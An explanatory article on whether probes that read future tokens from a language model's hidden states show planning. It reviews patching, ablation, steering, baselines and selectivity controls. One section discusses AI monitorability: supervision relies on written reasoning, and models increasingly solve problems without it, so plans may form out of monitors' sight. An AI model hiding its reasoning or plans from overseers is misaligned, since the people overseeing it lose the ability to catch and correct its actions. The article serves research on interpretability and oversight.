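# Do probes that read a model's future tokens or moves show that it plans?

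## What does it mean to read a model's future output from its present activations?

A neural network turns its input into an output through a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can often use these numbers to predict more than the network's next output. They have recovered words that a language model writes only later, and moves several turns ahead in a chess network. They usually do this with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a larger model's activations. Some researchers take a probe's success at predicting later outputs as a sign of planning, meaning that the network settles on a later step and chooses the present one to fit it. Others object that a later word can be predictable for more mundane reasons, which researchers cannot rule out with a probe alone. The dispute covers language models, the chess program Leela Chess Zero,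 and agents that have learned Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares.

### How a language model produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split their input into tokens (words or pieces of words). Models differ in where they split words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. For simplicity, every word here counts as one token.

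The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in large models, and each layer then updates that vector. The vector at one layer and one position is called a hidden state, or activation. A model with 40 layers, given the six tokens "Someone who handles financial records is", computes 240 hidden states, 40 for each token.

Each layer has two parts. One is a small network, called a multilayer perceptron, that processes each position separately. The other is attention, which lets a position collect information from its own hidden state and those of earlier positions, but not later ones. Through attention, the vector at "is" can come to hold information about finance. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It outputs one token, say "an", adds it to the text and runs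 again to get the next.

A plan formed at "is" would still be available after the model outputs "an". Each new run starts from only the text so far and the model's fixed weights, but earlier positions don't depend on later ones, so the hidden states at "is" are the same in every run. In practice, the software stores the parts it needs instead of computing them again. The position at "an" and every position after it can use these states through attention, which provides a physical route by which present activations could prepare future words.

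A chess network like Leela's takes in a board and outputs a move, and it holds a hidden state for each square. Here "the future" means the moves that would follow, rather than further text.

### How researchers train and score a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to predict the token two places ahead. They run the language model over many texts, record the hidden state at a chosen layer for each position, and pair it with the token two places later. They then train a probe on these pairs. The simplest probe is linear. It gives each candidate token v the score w_v · h + b_v, where h is the hidden state, and predicts the token with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's parameters, w and b, and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then measures how often the probe is right on texts not used to train it.

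That count is hard to interpret without a baseline, because common words and words inside stock phrases are easy to guess. A probe may also learn to do the task itself, in which case its accuracy overstates what the hidden state holds. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) mention both problems in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. They note that probing results may be informative only against a reasonable baseline, and in their own experiments they chose a quantity that the probe could not have computed by itself.

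The second problem gets worse as the probe gets more powerful. In the limit, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a probe measures the mutual information between a hidden state and a property, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This includes information in a form too complicated for the model to use. Many researchers prefer linear probes for this reason. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports the common view that a linear probe finds features the model uses, while a complex one risks inferring features it doesn't. The claim about linear probes is too strong, because a linear probe shows that the information is in the vector in a simple form that a later layer could easily read, but not that any later layer does read it.

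Probing has long had this limitation. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of studies between 2016 and 2019 that probed hidden states for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. The studies catalogued a large amount of information present in the models, but Barez, Wu and colleagues warn that researchers still have to consider what they can conclude from its presence. A property is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the hidden states, whether or not the model uses it.

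### Changing activations instead of reading them

Researchers find out what a model uses by altering its activations in the middle of a run and looking at what happens to the output. There are three common ways to alter them.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some of a model's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves a hidden state from the Eiffel Tower run, then runs the Colosseum sentence again with that vector put in at the same layer. If the model now outputs "Paris", the vector was enough to produce the difference between the two cases. If it still outputs "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else.

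In ablation, the researcher sets part of the activations, or part of the attention between positions, to zero and checks which abilities get worse. Some studies use an average value or random noise instead of zero. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) groups these variants with patching in one family of methods.

In steering, a researcher replaces the hidden state h with h + αv, where v is a vector that represents a concept and α sets the strength of the steering. For instance, v can be the average difference between hidden states on texts with and without the concept.

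Ablation gives stronger evidence than steering about how a model normally produces its output. If an ablation degrades the output, the ordinary run depended on what the researcher removed. Steering that changes the output shows only that the added vector can affect the model, because a large enough vector may produce a word through a process that the model never uses without intervention.

### Four explanations for one successful probe

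*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested language models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant". This sentence is a useful test because the writer must choose "a" or "an" before writing the noun, and "a bookkeeper" would also have been a good ending. A probe might read the hidden state at "is", where the model's next token is "an", and correctly predict that "accountant" will follow. At least four different things could be happening in the model at "is".

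The model may be using *look-ahead*, meaning that it has already arrived at "accountant" and outputs "an" because "accountant" starts with a vowel. If it also compared "accountant" with "bookkeeper" before settling on one, it would be doing *search*. To test for look-ahead, a researcher can change the representation of the profession at "is" and check how the article's probability changes. Ablating "accountant" should make "an" less likely. Patching in "biologist", from a run on "Someone who studies living organisms is", should make "a" more likely. The patch has to change only the profession, because by the last layers the hidden state at "is" also contains the choice of article. Swapping the entire vector would therefore carry over "a" whether or not the profession had determined that choice. Hanna and Ameisen intervened on the profession alone, and the probability of "an" fell in the 14-billion-parameter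 Qwen-3, the largest model whose internals they examined.

Under *pre-caching*, the model also computes "accountant" at "is", but this doesn't affect its choice of article. Perhaps it outputs "an" because that article is frequent after similar phrases. The model uses the computation one step later, when attention carries the result to the position at "an" and the model outputs "accountant". The same intervention, altering the profession at "is", therefore changes the noun but not the article. Cutting the attention from "an" back to "is" should also make the model worse at predicting the noun.

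*Breadcrumbs* are features that the model computes because they help it predict the next token, and that happen to be useful later. At "is", features showing that the sentence defines a person by their work help the model predict an article, and features showing that the subject is money slightly shift the odds between "a" and "an". One step later, the same features narrow the noun down to "accountant". A probe at "is" can combine them to predict "accountant", even though the model computed nothing there to help with that later word.

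Interventions have trouble separating breadcrumbs from pre-caching, because in both cases the later position uses what the earlier one computed. The two differ in why the model learned to compute it. Wu and colleagues, who proposed both terms, therefore changed the training. In *myopic training*, the loss at one position, which measures how badly the model predicted that token, cannot change what earlier positions compute, so training doesn't reward the model for preparing later words. If a model trained this way writes "accountant" as reliably as an ordinary one, breadcrumbs are enough to explain the ability. If it does markedly worse, the ordinary model was probably pre-caching.

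Lastly, the probe may have found an *unused correlate*. By the time the model reaches "is", attention has copied traces of "financial" and "records" into the hidden state there. The probe has learned in training that these traces go with "accountant", so it can infer the word from them. The model infers it only at "an", from the words "financial" and "records" themselves, without using the traces at "is". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* confirms that researchers can train successful probes on activations with no causal connection to the output. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, but no one would say that the model plans.

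If the probe reads an unused correlate, ablating what it reads changes neither "an" nor "accountant". This is the hardest of the four to establish because the evidence is the absence of an effect. The ablation could also have no effect because the model holds the same information in a second place, or because the researcher removed the wrong part of the vector.

The four explanations also overlap. Look-ahead is a claim about how the model uses a representation, whereas pre-caching and breadcrumbs are claims about what led the model to compute it. A model that works out "accountant" in order to choose between "a" and "an" is looking ahead. But "accountant" is also a breadcrumb by the definition above, because it helps predict the current token, the article, and so myopic training would reward computing it just as ordinary training does. Evidence for breadcrumbs is therefore evidence against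 preparation that brings no immediate benefit, but it doesn't show whether the model uses a later word when the current one depends on it.

### Why the answer matters

Developers supervise AI systems largely through what those systems write and do. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one AI system reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. A plan that existed only in hidden states would never appear in that text. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make such supervision possible are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning.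 In the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable. Unwritten calculation need not involve a plan, but an unwritten plan would have to form there. Probes could in principle let a supervisor look for such a plan in the hidden states. They would help only if what they decode also drives what the system does. Otherwise, they could report an intention on which the system never acts.

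## How much of a language model's coming text can be read in advance?

Under favourable conditions, researchers can predict the token after next from a single hidden state about half the time. They can also estimate an answer's length before the model starts writing it. How far ahead they can predict varies a great deal between tasks, and the significance of a prediction depends partly on whether someone could have guessed just as accurately from only the text so far.

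### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much a single hidden state contains about tokens beyond the next one. They knew of no earlier work to use as a baseline. They studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model outputs "New", then "York", then "City". The state at "in" has to contain "New", because the model predicts that token from it. Pal and colleagues wanted to know whether it also contains "York" and "City".

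Some later tokens are easy to guess because they complete common pairs, such as "New York". Pal and colleagues therefore counted adjacent tokens in 900,000 documents and used the counts to predict the token two places ahead. These predictions were right 20.1% of the time. The team's linear probes did only slightly better. At layer 14, the probes' accuracy was between 20% and 30% for every type of token except numbers, where it was lower.

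They then used the model itself as the decoder. They copied the state at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and checked whether the model continued with "New York City". This is activation patching, used here to find out what a vector contains. The method did no better than the pair counts with hand-written prompts. It worked much better when they replaced the prompt with ten vectors trained to make the patched run's predictions match the original ones, with accuracy above 48% at some layers.

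These figures come from fairly predictable text, since Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in that token. When GPT-J gave the next token a probability below 30%, the trained prompt recovered the token after it 26% of the time, compared with 95% when the probability was above 90%.

Accuracy fell surprisingly slowly with distance. On names that span several tokens, it was 44% two tokens ahead, 42% three ahead and 37% four ahead, similar to or slightly below the results on all text. But the patched runs, unlike the linear probes, also included the tokens in between. When the researchers tested for "City", the run already contained "New York", which would make "City" a good guess with little help from the patched state. The 37% therefore doesn't measure what one vector alone holds about the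 fourth token.

Pal and colleagues conclude that a hidden state encodes information about outputs more than one token ahead, but they do not call this planning. Their patching experiment shows that the model's own layers can turn that state into later words, which a linear probe cannot show. But the layers do this inside a different prompt, and the best results need a prompt trained for the purpose. It remains unclear whether GPT-J uses the state this way when it writes about Madison Square Garden.

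### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They probed hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, for properties of the entire response, including its length, the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem and the animal that would appear in a story. They also tried to predict which option a model would choose after explaining its reasoning, whether that option would be correct, and whether the model would judge a factual statement correctly. Their main experiments used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. The probes were small networks with one hidden layer.

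The reported measure for length is the rank correlation between predicted and actual values, which is 1 when the probe puts the responses in the right order and 0 when there is no relation. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.85 for models tuned to follow instructions, and between 0.41 and 0.64 for base models without that tuning. On a different set of prompts, it fell to between 0.47 and 0.64 for the tuned models. For the number of solution steps, the correlation was between 0.67 and 0.82 in the tuned models, and between 0.47 and 0.66 on a second set of problems. The probes for animals, answers and correctness all beat random guessing.

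Dong and colleagues call this strong evidence that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they read the prompt. But they define a model as planning a property of its response if a probe can predict that property to a non-trivial degree, so their conclusion follows by definition from the probe's success.

The prompt itself could explain much of that success. One example from Dong and colleagues asks why oceans are important to the global ecosystem. That question calls for a longer answer than one about the capital of France, and a probe could learn the difference even if the model had not planned a length. Dong and colleagues did ask for an explanation before the answer, so that the next token would not reveal the answer. Otherwise, if a model answered yes-or-no questions in either French or English, a probe might predict "oui" rather than "yes" just by detecting the language of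 the first token. But the probe can still use the prompt, and they compared it with random guessing rather than with a predictor that had only the prompt's text.

Their dataset also included responses cut off several tokens before the revealing word, with the hidden state taken at the cut. The main scores therefore mix predictions made from the prompt alone with predictions made partway through a response. The partial responses can't account for the whole effect, because accuracy was already high at the start when they tested positions separately for the story animal and the correctness of answers. Accuracy then dipped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret the dip as a phase of local, token-by-token writing between an initial outline and its completion. The dip is also consistent with a probe that reads the prompt, since the state at the end of the prompt probably summarises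 the request better than a state in the middle of a sentence does.

The models were poor at the same predictions. When asked to estimate the length of their answers, base models performed at about chance or worse, and tuned models did only marginally better. Dong and colleagues infer that models encode plans they cannot report, but leave the causal question to future work. The same gap would also appear if the probe computed the length from traces of the prompt and the model never did.

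For the animal task, Hanna and Ameisen gave each model the first sentence of a short children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. For each model, they kept only the stories with its four most common animals and trained a probe on the last token of the prompt to predict the animal. They scored the probes by F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications. Guessing among four equally common animals would score about 0.25. The probe reached 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama-3-8B, similar to the original result, and nearly 0.6 in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The other Qwen-3 models stayed below 0.5.

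They then paired prompts that had led to different animals and, in every layer, replaced the hidden states at the last token of one prompt with those from the other. Everything the probe could read at that position now came from the other story. If the model relied on that information, a story that had introduced a fox should now introduce the other story's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model they patched. In more than 70% of cases, the animal didn't change. They didn't patch Qwen3-32B because their software didn't support it.

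The models must mostly have determined the animal from something else, presumably the earlier prompt tokens, which the patch did not change. The probe was therefore largely reading a correlate that the models did not use, or at most one of several copies of the information. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the patch worked better in Llama-3-8B than in the other models, and that a strong effect might require changing several representations at once. They still consider planning unlikely here, because nothing earlier in the sentences prepares for the animal. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, and many other animals could be small and curious. They did not re-test the other properties, so the states that predict length or correctness may have more influence than those that predict the animal.

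### How the range depends on the task

Some tasks force a model to deal with later tokens early, and others don't. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared the two kinds. They were wary of probes, which can add computation of their own, and measured mutual information instead. For this they trained a network to compress a large set of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes, from which a second network tried to reconstruct the original states. One code, A, summarised nearly everything the model had computed while reading the prompt. Another code, B, summarised the final-layer state from which it later produced a particular token. They counted how often each pair of codes occurred together and calculated

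I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of code values a and b. The result is zero if the codes are independent, and grows the more one reveals about the other. They divided each value by the largest in the same experiment, so the results show only how the information changes with distance.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models with the GPT-3 architecture on each task. On sentences from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine which token may come next, the prompt's code shared the most information with the first generated token and about a fifth as much with the token ten places later. In a path-finding task, the prompt listed the connections in a graph and the model had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The shared information stayed high for later nodes, and on routes with two intermediate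 nodes it was higher for the second than for the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

They also looked for signs of search. Each graph contained two correct routes and a decoy, none of which shared intermediate nodes. For graphs that the model solved, they measured how much the prompt's code revealed about the correct route that the model had not written. With ordinary next-token training, this was 7.6 times as much as it revealed about the decoy on short routes, and 1.45 times as much on long ones. So the model represented the unused solution to some extent. This doesn't show that it compared the two routes, because a model that marked every node on a path to the goal would produce the same result.

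All of this evidence is correlational. Also, if a model always outputs its most likely token, the prompt determines the entire continuation, so the full hidden states on the prompt contain enough information to predict every later token whether or not the model plans. The values differ between tasks only because the compression discards most of the detail, so they depend on which details it keeps. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on the encoding, and write that they do not interpret mutual information as a direct measure of planning. They still conclude that language models exhibit internal planning whose extent varies with the task.

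In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a much shorter range in models that write out their reasoning before they answer (chain of thought). They studied Qwen3-32B and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that they trained further on their 12 tasks, expecting it to show as much planning as the tasks allow. Their probe compresses a hidden state into 256 numbers, transforms them and passes the result through the model's own output layer. They trained versions of the probe to predict the next eight tokens, the final answer and the total length of the reasoning.

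The clearest result comes from a task in which the model must determine whether a given digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. The prompt contains the entire list, so the answer is fixed before the reasoning begins. Both models worked through the list digit by digit. After the second-to-last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 for each model, which is about chance. After the last digit, the probability rose to 0.97 for the specially trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B.

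The models probably had no answer for the probe to find, since they also scored near chance when they had to answer without written reasoning. Without that evidence, the probe's failure could have meant that the answer was there in a form it couldn't read. The result also qualifies the objection to Dong and colleagues' probes, because a prompt can determine the answer without making it decodable. When a probe succeeds, either the model has done some of the computation or the property is simple enough for the probe to infer.

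On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and common sense, the probe detected signs of the final answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. On almost all the tasks, though, these early predictions were less accurate than the model's answers without reasoning, which were less accurate than its answers with reasoning. Xu and colleagues describe the early signal as a gist from pattern-matching rather than a precise plan. An imperfect probe would score below the model even if the model had a plan, so the comparison does not rule one out, but it gives no reason to assume one.

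Predictions of the reasoning text itself became less accurate within a few tokens. In the specially trained model, the correct token was among the probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two positions, and accuracy then declined towards the eighth. Accuracy held up better only in tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. The total length of the reasoning was hard to predict on most tasks. Digit counting was an exception, but in that task the reasoning grows with the length of the input list. The prediction failed in a task about following connections around a graph, where input length is a poor guide to reasoning length. Dong and colleagues' length probes could have benefited from similar cues in the input.

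Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic planning horizon" and mostly compute the next local step. They changed no activations, so their evidence is correlational too. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a long range in path-finding, but that task makes different demands. Their models had to write the route immediately, and a wrong first node could ruin it. A model with a chain of thought can follow the connections one at a time in writing, so it has less need to work anything out beforehand. The short range may also be specific to models that need to write out their working. GPT-6 Astra's ability to solve competition problems without doing so suggests that newer models can carry more of a solution in their hidden states.

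### Events in a story

In a long story, a writer might know that two characters will quarrel without having chosen the words, so Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, measured distance in events rather than tokens. They asked four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters to "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, marked 23,355 main events. It labelled each by whether something changed within a character, between characters or in the outside world, and an event could have more than one label. Three people checked the marked events in 30 of the stories, and at least two of the three accepted 91.9% of them.

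Jung and colleagues used linear probes at the end of each event to predict the labels of later events. They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when a probe ranks events with a label above those without it. A probe that rated every event the same would score the label's overall frequency. The probes for all four models beat this baseline for at least the next four events. Neighbouring events were 344 characters apart on average, so the fourth event was usually more than a thousand characters ahead.

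They then made the comparison that the prompt-based studies lacked. They turned the story so far into vectors with a separate embedding model, which converts text into numbers that represent its meaning. One version embedded the whole text at once and another averaged the embeddings of its parts. They trained the same kind of linear predictor on these vectors. For the next event, the hidden states were better in all four models:

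| Model | Score for the next event | Gain over label frequency | Gain over the better text-only predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 |

From the second event onwards, the hidden states did not significantly outperform both text-only predictors in any model. Most of what a probe can predict about distant events may therefore be predictable by any attentive reader. A story with an unresolved feud, for example, will probably have another confrontation, whoever writes it. The advantage for the next event is more interesting, but it might shrink against a stronger text-only predictor. Embeddings of only the recent text did better than the two main text-only predictors in three of the models, though still worse than the hidden states.

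Jung and colleagues also tried steering the models. They took the direction that the probe used to predict a social event, meaning a change between characters, and added it to the hidden states at every step from the end of the prompt to the end of the story. In OLMo, at the second-highest of six strengths, adding the direction raised the share of social events by 17 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At the highest strength the effects grew to 26 and 33 points, but 7 of the 100 stories steered towards social events contained no events. Gemma had the most accurate probes of the four models, yet steering it in either direction reduced the share of social events at higher strengths, and much of its text degenerated.

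So a direction that predicts the next event well does not always control it. Even in OLMo, Jung and colleagues say, the experiment does not show that the state at the end of one event causes the next when nobody intervenes. They consider their results compatible both with breadcrumbs and with a loose form of planning, in which the model narrows down what may plausibly happen without fixing a sequence of events.

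## When does a probe succeed although the model plans nothing?

A probe can predict later output for at least three reasons that involve no planning. The text so far may already make certain words likely, the probe may compute the answer itself, or the hidden state may hold information that the model never uses. Researchers developed most of the controls for these problems around 2019 and 2020, for probes of grammar. Recent studies have adapted them to newer models, though each control has its own gaps.

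### A future that follows from the text

The simplest case is Hanna and Ameisen's example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6. To continue the series, the model only has to add two to the last number. When it has just written 6, its hidden state contains the 6, and a probe trained on many such series can learn that 12 comes three steps later. The probe would always be right, even though the model had computed nothing beyond 8.

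Ordinary text has looser regularities of the same kind. Suppose a model writes 1,000 short sentences. Of these, 500 mention tea, followed by "in a cup" 400 times and "in a mug" 100 times. Another 300 mention wine, followed by "in a glass" 270 times, and 200 mention soup, followed by "in a bowl" 180 times. A probe reads the hidden state at "tea", "wine" or "soup" and predicts the token three places later. That state has to distinguish the three words because the model has just read one of them. A probe that answers "cup" for tea, "glass" for wine and "bowl" for soup is right 400 + 270 + 180 = 850 times, or 85%. That is 45 points better than always guessing "cup", which would be right 40% of the time. Yet the model may work out the container only when it reaches "a".

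The natural control is a second predictor given only the text. Here, a predictor given the word "tea" would also score 85%, so the hidden state adds nothing. Jung and colleagues made this comparison with text embeddings. Another control uses a weaker model's hidden states on the same text. If these predict the stronger model's later words as well as its own hidden states do, the probe's success is no evidence that the stronger model prepared those words.

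*Why2Speak* (2026) tested probes of a model's decision on whether to intervene in a situation against a text-only control, a classifier based on the words in the prompt. The probes did only modestly better than the classifier before the model wrote out its reasoning, and substantially better afterward. The early signal was therefore mostly available in the prompt, and the model seems to have reached much of its decision while writing.

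The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) probed for whether a model's answers to physics problems were sensitive to a shortcut. It scored predictors by AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The probe beat a word-based classifier by 0.11, but it beat a simple predictor fitted to the model's uncertainty by only 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to +0.141. The paper recommends comparing probes with a fitted baseline on the same cases by default. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared linear probes on general text with word frequencies, which are a weak baseline by that standard because they ignore the context. The probes did no better than word frequencies at eight tokens ahead. They did better at shorter distances, but that advantage could still come from the text.

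Sion (2026) found a leak in the design of *Before the Choice* before running any probe. Gemma-4-31B read a description of a small graph with rewards at the ends of its paths and had to choose between two first moves. Sion wanted to know whether the hidden state just before the answer also represented the path the model would not take, and originally planned to test this by predicting where that path ended. But in all 300 pilot graphs, it ended at the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a predictor could find the endpoint by comparing numbers.

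Sion switched to predicting the second place on the unchosen path, and counted a success only when the probe was right on both graphs in a related pair. The probe succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, about as often as guessing would (2.8%). A predictor that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, without tracing the paths, succeeded on 19.5%. A probe score of 15% would therefore have looked impressive next to guessing, even though it was lower than this predictor's score.

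Comparing a probe with a text-only predictor cannot settle whether the model plans. If the predictor is too weak, the probe can beat it even when the model plans nothing. If the predictor is powerful enough, it can always match the probe, because the text determines the hidden states and the predictor could in principle repeat the model's computation. A tie doesn't rule out planning, because the model might compute "cup" at "tea" even though the word "tea" alone predicts "cup" just as well.

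### A probe that computes the answer

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn without help from the model. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. The model cannot have prepared these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined

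selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real task may reflect a greater ability to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely changed its accuracy on the real task. Dong and colleagues' probes for response length and story animals also had one hidden layer, so a control task would have been informative for those probes.

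In the tea example, a control task might assign "spoon" to tea, "door" to wine and "lamp" to soup. A probe could learn these three pairs perfectly, giving a selectivity of 85 − 100 = −15 points, a clear sign that the probe needs only the current word. The problem is harder to detect in the counting model. If its hidden state represents the current number along one direction, a linear probe can easily learn to add six, but it cannot learn a random answer for each of several hundred numbers. Selectivity would be high even though the probe did the addition. High selectivity therefore shows only that the probe did not memorise the answers word by word, although Barez and colleagues write that it indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

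Low selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that uses prompts and found that it scored 74.5% on a random tagging task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by this measure, but the paper's other tests suggested that it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that the probe alone learns the random labels. If it did, it should learn them equally well from any representation.

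A control task also has to randomise labels in a way that tests for shortcuts, such as recognising position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer to a task when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average AUROC gap of about 0.28 in a Llama model with eight billion parameters and 0.26 in a slightly smaller Qwen model. Probes for future tokens need similar controls, because some words are much more common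 near the end of a sentence or a line.

Researchers also train the same probe on a network with random weights, as they did for Leela. A random network has not learned to plan, so the probe's accuracy there comes from the input or from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, and a linear probe still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer. But selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words in the trained layer. Similar accuracies can therefore have different causes. A higher score on the trained network is also ambiguous, because training may only have made the current topic easier to read.

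Sion's later tests exposed another way for a probe to find the answer. A probe that can identify the place on the chosen path may be able to identify the place on the unchosen path by elimination. Sion therefore built pairs of prompts in which the model's choice and the vectors for the candidate places stayed identical, while the correct place on the unchosen path changed. A probe that relies only on the unchanged parts gives the same answer for both prompts, so it can be right at most 50% of the time. Sion's probe scored 52.1%, which was not significantly higher (p = 0.18). A score clearly above 50% would have ruled out elimination but not every other explanation, because the prompts still differed in the rules that determined the correct place.

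### Information that the model does not use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present using the networks' representations. For one type of network, their accuracy was 82.8%, compared with 82.9% when the training data included both tenses. Much of the information about tense came from pretrained word vectors. Without them, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same for both versions and above the 50% expected from guessing.

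In one artificial task, a network had to compare the first letters of two strings. Some strings also had the letter "c" inserted at random later on, where it had no bearing on the answer. Probes still detected the "c" well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that networks keep it when they have spare capacity.

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information. They trained a linear probe and deleted the directions it used. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing the hidden state h with

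h′ = h − (w · h) w.

They then trained a new probe on what was left, deleted its directions too, and continued until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. They tested the language model BERT on predicting words from its last layer, with these results (all in per cent):

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
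|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

BERT evidently used parts of speech, but removing information about phrase boundaries did no harm. Across all six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removing the property. The large effect for parts of speech makes the result for phrase boundaries more credible, because it shows that the method can detect information that matters.

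A single probe can also rely partly on features the model uses but mostly on others. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) examined a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B represents a statement as true. The study split the model's hidden states into separate features and compared those most aligned with the probe to those the model used for its answer. The two sets overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating the shared features changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, while ablating an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and random features 1%. The gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output is smaller in some models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), the directions that revealed a concept's parent category had fairly strong effects on output in two Llama models but only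 weak ones in Qwen3-14B.

The layer a probe reads also matters, because information can be readable in a layer where it no longer affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the positions showing the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same positions changed the answer even though probes could read little about the count there. Similarly, later positions in a language model do not attend to the last layer's output. If a probe finds a future word there, that word can affect later tokens only through the next token the model outputs or through copies in earlier layers.

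### Why a failed intervention can mislead

An intervention may have no effect because it missed a copy of the information, as may have happened in Hanna and Ameisen's test of the story animal. Even when an edit removes all the linear information at one layer, the model may restore it later. Elazar and colleagues deleted part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers and trained new probes on later layers. Accuracy there was only 6 to 13 points below the original level. The later layers could have recovered the property from related information that the linear edit left in place.

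The result for phrase boundaries also depends on the task and the layer. In the test above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, slightly more than random removal did. Removing this information from the middle layers had a larger effect, so BERT may use phrase boundaries before the last layer.

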